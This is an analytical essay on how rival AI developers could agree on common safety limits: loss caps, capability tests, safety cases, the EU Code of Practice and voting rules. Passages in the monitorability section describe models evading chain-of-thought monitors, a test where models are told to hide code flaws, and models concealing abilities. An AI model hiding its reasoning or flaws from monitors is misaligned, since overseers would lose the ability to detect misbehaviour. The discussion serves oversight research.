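Jared Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary by oaoage, lists them: loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing the training setup or test format, and a cap would push effort towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan adds that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not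 their levels, because each company tests on its own code.

The evidence for the first drawback is strong. Kaplan compared several models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
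| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. Among GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

Outsiders would have as much trouble checking a limit based on this index as one based on OpenAI's private code. Anthropic adapted the index from a public one by the research group Epoch AI and added hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public index's.

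Critics are also right that loss is easy to game. A developer under a cap wants its model to look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would catch that trick at once. To catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data and then train the model a little further to bring out any hidden ability. Some cases may have no clear answer. A developer that starts training its models to predict several tokens at a time might be evading the limit or might have found a better method.

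Kaplan's prediction about reinforcement learning is harder to test, because no developer has yet worked under such a cap. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a partial estimate, based on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov used each model's loss and release date to predict its score on Epoch's public index. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%.

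If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is unsure that it does. The developers in the sample were free to improve pretraining. A capped developer would have more reason to put its staff and chips into work other than pretraining, so progress could slow by less than half.

A cap can also delay gains in ability without preventing them. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, when discussing Kaplan's post, that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods while the cap held. If regulators then relaxed it, or one company broke it, ability could jump almost to the level it would have reached without the cap. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict work on new pretraining methods. They still support a cap on loss without this restriction, provided that a reasonable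 third party judges compliance, because it would give people more time and give regulators a first standard to improve.

### Monitorability as the first test

In an essay, Pachocki asked developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to stay within them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman and Brockman developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin reported that they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

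Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from what a model writes and does whether it is misbehaving. The main method today is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to have better tools, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, before they go further.

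A standard would have to turn this into a test. For example, evaluators could tell a model to hide a flaw in its code on 100 tasks and to work honestly on another 100, then count how many flaws a monitor catches and how many honest runs it flags by mistake. The standard would need to set a minimum for the first number and a maximum for the second, because a monitor could catch every flaw by flagging every run. It would also have to forbid developers from training a model to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behavior.

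*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, gathers evidence that models with lower loss, and so lower perplexity, can do more work without writing down their reasoning. If so, better pretraining would make a model more capable but leave less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. A change in architecture can add to the effect, so two models with the same loss may not be equally easy to monitor. OpenAI has published the relationship for its own models, and draganover wants every frontier laboratory to do the same.

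This makes monitorability a sensible first test, because it measures something overseers need. Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.76 alone how dangerous a model is or how it compares with people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Regulators who chose the next number on that scale in advance would also be guessing.

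OpenAI has left the hardest questions open. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. Pachocki suggested that laboratories agree on common ways to test models and check one another's safety claims. Competitors would then partly determine each developer's score.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

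Regulators worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons can also test models for those abilities directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 20 of 100 novices succeeded alone and 35 of 100 succeeded with the model, the model would have raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. Some developers name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with only basic technical training make and use a weapon of mass destruction.

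A capability test measures the potential for harm much more directly than a count of computing operations does, and its result includes whatever reinforcement learning has added. But testing costs more, and a trial with human volunteers can take months, by which time the developer may have a newer model. Government institutes and outside firms can run the tests, but only if developers give them enough access.

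Results from rival developers can be compared only if they all use the same test procedure. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, distinguishes a benchmark, which is the set of tasks, from an evaluation, which also includes the test conditions and the grading method. If a standard specified only the benchmark, one firm could give its model a day and good software tools while another gave its model an hour and no tools. The second firm's model would look safer. In a request for research proposals, Open Philanthropy argued that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected.

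Tests become outdated as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was for years a standard measure of language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. A test of dangerous abilities can also become too easy. Once every new model breaks into all fifty simulated networks, the test still shows that the basic safeguards are necessary, but it can't show which models need stronger ones.

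Companies also control the thresholds in their current policies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's Astra model had recently come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks when the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. The rewrite could make the rules stricter or looser. Under a common standard, a developer whose model was approaching a threshold could not make that choice alone.

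### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, unlike compute, loss and test scores, which are numbers. It can cover dangers that no existing test measures, and it can change with the technology without anyone having to choose a new threshold.

OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines for these documents, published on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, the phase of training that a loss limit leaves out, and the two proposals make more sense together.

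The company describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. OpenAI expects the guidelines to change as it learns more.

Safety cases are the hardest of the four to compare. Two developers can submit arguments with different structures, and a reviewer has to decide whether each is good enough. Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a perplexity limit, which at least involves a concrete number. The developer also knows much more about its model than the reviewer does and can choose what to emphasise. A standard could narrow that freedom by listing the claims every safety case must prove and the evidence each claim requires.

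### Who reaches the limit first

Kaplan's figures show that the choice of measure can decide which firm has to stop. If Alder's model had the scores of GPT-4.5 and Birch's had those of o3, a rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would stop Alder, at 0.876, and let Birch continue, at 0.902. A rule that stopped any model above 145 on the capability index would do the reverse, since Birch would score 149 and Alder 137. Each firm could make an honest technical case for the measure that stops its rival.

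The same conflict would arise with the other measures.

| Basis of the rule | Licensee with an advantage | Licensee at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | One with efficient algorithms or few chips | One that relies on very large training runs |
| Pretraining loss | One that is strongest at reinforcement learning | One that is strongest at pretraining |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | One whose models are weak at hacking and biology | One that sells to security firms or drug makers |
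| Safety case | One with a large safety staff | A small newcomer |

The details of a measure can matter as much as its type. A loss test that used only computer code would give lower scores to models trained heavily on code, so a company that specialises in programming tools would reach the limit earlier. Ivanov's results suggest this effect may be modest, since switching between code, web pages and other text barely changed the main estimate. Where regulators set the limit also matters. If they set it at the leader's current loss, the leader would have to stop improving its pretraining while its rivals caught up. If they set it much lower, the leader could keep its advantage for longer.

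OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions partly match what each company already does. OpenAI has years of perplexity records. Anthropic prefers to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic wants outside evaluators working inside the company to verify such numbers, a practice it had already promised to adopt. If either company's approach became the standard, that company would have less to change than its competitors.

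That does not show that either company chose its position for commercial reasons. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, and Kaplan accepted a similar disadvantage by replying with Anthropic's curve. Pachocki and Kaplan also have different dangers in mind. Kaplan is mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without human oversight. A measure of AI's role in research is more directly relevant to that danger than a measure of text prediction.

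Alder and Birch disagree less than it seems, because both would combine several measures, but they would still have to agree on how to combine them. A rule that stopped a model for crossing either line would stop both companies' models, while a rule that stopped a model only for crossing both would stop neither.

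## Drafting the text with the regulated firms in the room

Alder and Birch could argue for months over how to combine their measures, or they could have someone else write the standard while they comment on the drafts. The European Union chose the second method for its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter sets detailed rules for frontier models. The companies that build those models took part in the drafting but did not control the wording.

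### Who wrote the code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify how. As Lacourt explains in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that help put these duties into practice. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the codes, three months before the duties took effect.

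The AI Office appointed 13 outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs instead of asking the companies for a first version. Its selection criteria included independence and the absence of financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on safety, which covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. The safety chairs were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and a former member of the European Parliament, Marietje Schaake.

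Work began on 30 September 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants were due to discuss the first draft, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. They included model developers, small companies, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336.

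Developers could answer the same surveys as everyone else, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs. Separate meetings are useful when a company needs to explain how it trains or protects a model, but they also make it harder for other participants to challenge what the company says.

The timetable probably helped large companies too, because a company with a full-time policy team can respond to a long technical draft in a few weeks more easily than a small charity can. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment. The second followed in December, with comments due by 15 January. The third came out on 11 March, about a month late, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted, and participants had 19 days to respond. The chairs delivered the final text on 10 July, almost ten weeks after the legal deadline.

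The chairs chose the wording without a vote by participants. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judged whether the code was adequate, and each developer decided whether to sign. No company could veto a clause, but the companies still had leverage because a safety code that no frontier developer signed would have achieved little.

### The fight over outside evaluators

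The first draft included a broad duty for signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", and it named the AI Office and third-party evaluators as possible testers. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the AI Act itself did not yet provide for such audits.

The chairs explained their next changes in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers had objected that outside evaluation was too new for a strict mandate and that the tests could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared compulsory testing would become a system of government approval before release. Other participants wanted a stricter duty than the one in the first draft.

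The chairs narrowed the duty. A developer would need outside assessors for a particular risk only if it lacked the expertise to assess that risk, or if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own staff and explain why. It could also reject an assessor's recommendations, as long as it recorded the disagreement.

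The think tank interface called outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the process and described growing industry opposition. The third draft nevertheless made it harder for developers to excuse themselves from outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed those changes but criticised much of the draft.

The final text makes outside evaluation the default. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the wording, which allows two exceptions.

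The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Suppose Alder releases a small model that scores below its flagship on every relevant test. Alder can skip outside evaluation if it also foresees no materially different way for the small model to cause harm and knows of no other reason to think it riskier. Alder's next flagship would rarely qualify, because it would normally score higher than the last one. Alder must also know enough about the earlier model's design and safeguards, so it could hardly use Birch's secret model for the comparison. One weakness is that any model released before the code was published can serve as the safe example without going through the code's own assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to doubt its safety.

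The second exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Under the second draft, it only had to justify the absence.

Under the code, evaluators should also get enough computing power, enough time (20 business days as a guide for most tests) and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must not depend on the developer for their finances, operations or management.

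The companies did succeed in arguing against prior approval, so developers still decide whether to release a model. A developer must give the AI Office its full safety report only when it releases the model, and the Office can allow a further 15 business days if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim report.

### A shorter list of risks

The drafts also changed which dangers every signatory has to assess.

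| Draft | Outside evaluation before release | Risks that every signatory must assess |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | "Sufficient" independent testing | Six, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination |
| Second, December 2024 | Only if the model may add risk or the developer lacks expertise | Five, with automated AI research now part of loss of human oversight |
| Third, March 2025 | Harder to avoid than in the second draft | Discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights become optional |
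| Final, July 2025 | Required, with two exceptions | Four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |

The law firm DLA Piper listed the original six. The second draft stopped listing automated AI research separately, although the final definition of loss of control still includes models that autonomously create or improve other AI models. Developers therefore have to consider the danger that most concerns Anthropic's Kaplan, but they do not have to set a separate limit for it.

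The loss of coverage for discrimination was more disputed. The chairs argued that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including EU rules on data protection and online platforms. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, countered that existing laws do not deal with the risks to fundamental rights that come from the models themselves.

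Under the final text, developers must still consider privacy, discrimination and many other subjects when they look for further systemic risks, but each developer decides which of them qualify. Every developer must treat the four named risks as systemic and define measurable levels of danger for them, including at least one that its model has not yet reached.

The shorter list does not weaken the rules on weapons or cyberattacks, and it may help a small regulator focus on the most serious dangers. But it also gives the companies less to do. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticized the third draft, saying that the safeguards had become considerably weaker since the first draft and that the code largely drew on what companies were already doing.

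### A common procedure without a common threshold

Another change matters more for a standard meant to bind rivals equally. The second draft asked developers to define their risk levels, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", but the final rules on risk levels omit that request. Each company describes and justifies its own levels and says which safeguards it would add at each one.

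Alder could therefore decide that a model becomes too dangerous when it breaks into ten of fifty test networks, while Birch chooses thirty. Both could follow the code's procedure if they justified their choices and left a suitable safety margin. The AI Office could question Birch's reasoning, but the code would give it no number to enforce. In the terms of the invented clause on network attacks, the code closely regulates the test method and the evidence but leaves the threshold to the licensee.

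The third draft also dropped the performance indicators, which had included numerical targets. One target was for companies to describe the safeguards for 100% of their risk levels or state that none yet existed. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead.

Protection for whistleblowers also shrank. The second draft made it a separate commitment, with a list of possible indicators such as anonymous reporting channels. In the final chapter, a promise not to retaliate is one of several examples of a healthy risk culture. EU law already protects many whistleblowers, but in a statement published with the final code, the chairs cited the limits of current protections and asked the AI Office to open its own channel for AI disclosures.

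Some changes that companies requested probably improved the code. The first draft required a developer's safety report to match the documents it used for its own release decisions. Some respondents warned that lawyers might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. Someone who had never worked in such a company might not have foreseen that problem. The chairs removed the requirement and instead asked the developer to give the reasoning behind its release decisions.

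Not every company wanted weaker rules. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, objected in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the third draft, that the text now discouraged developers from sharing their evaluations. It wanted an open exchange of tests and results, which would help small developers and outside researchers. Companies disagreed in the drafting according to how they build and distribute their models, so "industry" is too broad a label for them.

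### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, saying that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, the company called the copyright provisions an "over-reach" and other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Dividing the code into chapters let the EU secure a frontier developer's agreement on safety, which a dispute over copyright might otherwise have prevented. TechInformed reported that no Chinese company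 was on the first list of signatories.

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed only part of it. This count is a poor guide to frontier safety, because many of the signatories do not make the most advanced models. The chairs wrote the safety chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its duties.

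The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, offers a better guide. Its November 2025 comparison of outside safety testing covered eight leading developers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are on the Commission's list for the safety chapter, directly or through a parent company, while Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not. If these eight were the licensees in a worldwide scheme, half would have stayed outside the common text.

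According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign the code must still show in some other way that it meets the AI Act. Signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, although according to the code's objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta evidently judged that these benefits were worth less than its freedom to choose another method. A licensing regime could make refusal harder by making the common standard a condition of the licence, but the companies would then have more reason to fight over every draft.

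### Review and enforcement

The chairs recommended a review at regular intervals, such as every two years, so that companies could plan around a predictable schedule. Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance, and emergency updates could take effect at once in "very rare and exceptional cases". But two years is a long time in frontier AI. In July 2025 the chairs named OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models, and by November 2026 OpenAI was publishing figures for GPT-6.2.

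Developers also have some control over updates. The preamble to the third draft let the AI Office encourage and facilitate changes, but it kept "the need for Signatories to sign such updates". A company could accept the first edition and refuse a stricter second one, but it would then have to prove its compliance another way.

The final text partly remedies this by tying many duties to the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. If researchers invent a better way to detect a model that hides its abilities, signatories should start using it without waiting for an amendment. They must also reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months and, unless an exception applies, update the reports on their most capable models every six months. But the leading developers produce much of the state of the art themselves, so a method they all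 neglect may never become part of it.

Companies also remain involved after the drafting. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Such a group can settle practical questions quickly, but it can also interpret a vague phrase such as "adequate access" leniently if people who would argue for a stricter reading are absent.

The Commission could not enforce the new duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Its powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have an extra year, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Until August 2026, a developer that applied the code loosely risked mainly its reputation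 and its standing with the AI Office, but since then it has risked losing access to the European market for its newest models.

### The standards committee

The code may be temporary. Its drafters described it as a possible "bridge" to a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has formally accepted such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply, which is not true of a company that follows the code. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that the AI Act relies heavily on these standards.

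The committee responsible for AI is JTC 21, which two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards were for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, not specifically for frontier models. The deadline was 30 April 2025.

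JTC 21 works differently from the code's chairs. Experts join through their national standards bodies, and those bodies vote on the finished texts. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part through European organisations, but those organisations have no vote. The experts try to reach consensus at each stage, and a draft goes through a public enquiry before adoption.

The committee missed its deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that allowed a standard to be published after a successful enquiry, without a separate final vote. The following month the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, until the supporting standards and guidance were ready. Under the proposal, the rules would apply by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system.

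The delay shows how a standards committee can affect a law it cannot amend. Legislators had set a date, companies said they could not comply without the standards, and the Commission proposed to move the date. This can happen without anyone on the committee acting in bad faith, but a company that wants more time gains from every month of disagreement and may have its own experts on the committee.

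The code took a little over nine months from its opening meeting to the final text, while JTC 21 had almost two years and needed more. Some of that difference is because JTC 21 had a harder job. It had to write several standards for products as different as medical devices and hiring software, and make them precise enough to support a presumption of compliance. The code's safety chapter covered only a handful of companies and could let them set the hardest numbers themselves. Still, the chairs' power to settle arguments by choosing the wording must have saved time.

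### Counting seats and finding expertise

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of the JTC 21 committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Companies can pay staff to attend years of technical meetings, while university researchers and charity workers often have to find the time and money elsewhere.

A count of seats is a rough measure of influence. It treats a consultant for a public agency the same as one for a large developer, and it does not show whose wording the committee adopted. A single well-prepared expert can shape a clause that twenty others have barely read. Developers' objections clearly changed the code's text, even though a seat count would show almost no industry presence on its drafting team, whose chairs could not have financial interests in the outcome.

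Company participation is usually defended on the grounds that only developers have the necessary technical knowledge, which is close to true for some questions. Developers know how their training runs work, which safeguards failed in private tests, and how long a security upgrade takes. Outsiders who wrote a rule without that information could easily require something useless or impossible.

The history of the code supports a narrower version of the claim, that drafters have to consult people who work for the regulated firms but don't have to work for them themselves. Nine of the 13 independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of the three safety working groups, wrote the safety chapter in less than a year. A drafting body can ask for evidence in writing, publish it where secrecy is unnecessary, and give its reasons for accepting or rejecting each request, as the chairs did in their second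 draft.

Governments can also hire the expertise. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs praised the AI Office's staff but warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. They supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people, with 200 working on the Act as a whole. They held up Britain's AI Security Institute as an example to follow. It had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching candidates directly, paying salaries unusually high for government and shortening the hiring process.

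## Consensus, voting and the pull toward the weakest acceptable rule

The EU could appoint chairs to settle the wording of its code because a law already bound the companies. Nobody has that kind of authority over the United States and China, so a standard for licensees in both countries would need the consent of some or all of the parties. The number that must consent largely determines how strict the standard can be.

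### The law of the least ambitious program

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, studied how governments around the north-east Atlantic managed the fish stocks they shared. In *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), Underdal formulated the "law of the least ambitious program": if a measure needs every significant party's agreement, and the parties judge it only on its own merits, they will adopt nothing stronger than the least enthusiastic party will accept.

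The law can fail if a majority can bind a reluctant party, or if that party gets something else in return for agreeing.

A small model shows how the law works. The current rule has a stringency of 1, and five licensees would ideally set it at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Each licensee prefers whichever of two rules is closer to its ideal, and accepts a new rule if it is exactly as close as the current one. A licensee with an ideal of *x* will therefore accept any increase up to 2*x* − 1, which is as far above its ideal as the current rule is below it. The five limits are 3, 7, 9, 13 and 17.

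Under unanimity, the rule can rise only to the lowest limit, which is 3. If four votes out of five are enough, the licensee with an ideal of 2 can no longer block a higher rule, and the ceiling is 7. If three votes are enough, the ceiling is 9.

| Votes needed | Highest rule from a start of 1 | Highest rule from a start of 3 | Rules that no vote can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 3 | No rise possible | 2 to 9 |
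| Four of five | 7 | 5 | 4 to 7 |
| Three of five | 9 | 7 | 5 only |

Once the rule stands at 3, it is above the least ambitious licensee's ideal, so under unanimity that licensee will block any further rise, even though the other four all want a stricter rule.

A modest first step can make this worse. If the five agree on 2 as an interim measure, the least ambitious licensee has exactly what it wants and would block even a move to 3. Unanimity allows the largest improvements when the existing rule is very bad. From a starting rule of 0, the same licensee would accept anything up to 4, because 0 is at least as far from its ideal.

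The ceilings are only upper limits, and where the rule ends up below them depends on who writes the proposal, as Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in a 1978 article on controlled agendas. With three votes needed, the licensee with an ideal of 9 could get a rule of 9 by making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. That rule wouldn't last if others could make proposals later, since four of the five would prefer something lower. Repeated majority votes move the rule to 5, the middle ideal. The economist Duncan Black published this median voter result in 1948.

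Licensees also have reason to misstate their ideals. If the least ambitious one has an ideal of 2 but persuades the others that its ideal is 1.5, they will believe that it would reject anything above 2, so they will offer 2.

### When the least ambitious licensee can leave

A majority vote binds a licensee only while it stays in the scheme. Suppose the licensee whose ideal stringency is 2 will accept a rule of 4, because the licence gives it customers and access to chips, but will leave if the rule is any stricter. Outside the scheme, it returns to a stringency of 1. The other four can then choose between a rule of 4 that covers all five licensees and a stricter rule, up to 7, that covers only themselves.

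Which choice is safer depends on how quickly extra stringency reduces risk. The table gives the yearly chance of at least one serious accident under two invented assumptions. In the middle column, a developer at stringency 1 has a 9% chance of an accident, and each further point of stringency lowers that chance by one percentage point. In the right-hand column, the chance starts at 8% and each further point of stringency halves it.

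| Arrangement | Each point removes one percentage point | Each point halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 3 (unanimity) | 30% | 10% |
| All five at 4 | 27% | 5% |
| Four at 7, one outside at 1 | 19% | 8% |

If risk falls steadily with each added precaution, the stricter rule is worth adopting even if one member leaves. But if the first few precautions remove most of the risk, the developer that leaves accounts for nearly all the remaining danger, and the other four gain little from the stricter rule. Frontier AI could resemble either case. For instance, basic security might stop most thefts of a model's weights, while preventing loss of control might require precautions that only a very strict rule would include.

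The five licensees are also equally dangerous in the model. In practice, a licensee two years behind the frontier can leave without doing much harm, but if the leader leaves, the rule no longer covers the most capable AI models. A firm that leaves can also take business from those that stay, as in the earlier example of Alder and Birch, and that would make the remaining firms less willing to accept a strict rule.

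### How ISO decides that it has consensus

Many standards bodies try to avoid the veto by defining consensus as something less than unanimity. ISO, the international standards organisation, defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The definition also requires an effort to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note to the definition adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

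ISO's procedural rules, its Directives, let the leaders of each committee decide case by case whose interests count under this definition and whether opposition is sustained. Objectors have a right to be heard, and the leaders must try to resolve their objections, but they don't have to succeed. If the leaders are unsure whether a committee draft has consensus, they can treat a two-thirds majority of the participating countries that vote as sufficient.

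A full draft then goes to ISO's national members, which have one vote each. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members, the countries that take an active part in the committee, are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons.

Suppose 24 participating countries vote 16 to 8 for a draft. The draft passes the two-thirds test but fails the quarter test, because a third of the votes are negative and the limit is a quarter. If 12 other member countries also vote, all in favour, the negative share falls to 8 out of 36, or 22%, and the draft passes. When only participating members vote, a draft needs three-quarters of the votes to pass both tests.

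With the five licensees, ISO's tests would work like the four-of-five rule. One objection is 20% of the votes and doesn't block the draft, but two are 40% and do. The ceiling is therefore 7 instead of 3. A licensing regime could not simply copy this result, though, because ISO's members are countries. The United States would have one vote for all its frontier developers, the same as a country that has none. ISO standards are also voluntary, so a country that loses a vote can usually ignore the standard, but it would fight harder over a condition for keeping a licence.

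### Rough consensus and delay in internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that computers use to exchange data, goes further and avoids voting. It has no formal membership. Engineers take part as individuals, mostly by email, and the chair of each working group decides when the group has reached "rough consensus". Under the IETF's 1998 guidelines for working groups, that means somewhere between 51% and 99% agreement.

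Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that the chair should weigh objections instead of counting supporters. Participants at a meeting may hum for or against a proposal, but the hum is meant to start a discussion of the objections. Rough consensus exists when the group has addressed every issue, even if it has not accommodated every objector. A proposal with a hundred people in favour and five against might lack rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has answered. Five supporters could prevail over a hundred opponents if the hundred merely repeated an objection that the group had already examined and rejected. Anyone who thinks the chair has judged wrongly can appeal.

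Under this method, a licensee that opposed the test on fifty simulated networks would have to explain what was wrong with it. It could not have the test dropped just because its own model would fail. The chair's judgement would replace the vote, so all the licensees would have to trust the chair to tell a technical flaw from a commercial complaint. Such a chair would be hard to find, and American and Chinese developers might disagree more about whom to choose than about the test.

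Rough consensus can also be slow when money is at stake. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) examined why the IETF took longer to produce standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a commercial business. In Simcoe's model, participants can accept the current draft or hold out for one that suits them better, and they have more reason to hold out when the design affects profits.

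Simcoe tested the idea on the IETF's records, measuring how long each document took to get from first draft to publication and using participants' email addresses to estimate how many people in each working group came from companies. The comparison group was documents that the IETF publishes for information or as experiments. These go through much the same process but don't become standards, so companies have less reason to fight over them. Proposed standards took longer to publish when more of the participants came from companies. The comparison documents showed no similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the delays arose because the IETF had become busier or the technology harder. Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflict over who would benefit.

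The comparison is careful but not randomised, so companies may have joined the groups whose standards were going to be difficult anyway. Even so, the problem would probably be worse for AI safety, because a frontier developer may not want a safety standard at all. Companies that argue over an internet standard usually all want one, because their products have to work together.

### A food standard that passed by two votes

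Voting can end a deadlock, but the losers may ignore the result. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two United Nations agencies set up to write food standards, argued for years about ractopamine, a drug farmers add to feed to make pigs and cattle leaner. The United States allowed it, while the European Union and China banned it. Codex's rules tell members to make every effort to reach consensus and to vote only if that fails.

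Scientific advisers to the commission had concluded that low residues in meat were safe. The EU's food safety authority disagreed in 2009, partly because the main human study had only six volunteers. In July 2012 the commission voted 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, to adopt maximum residue levels, including 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle.

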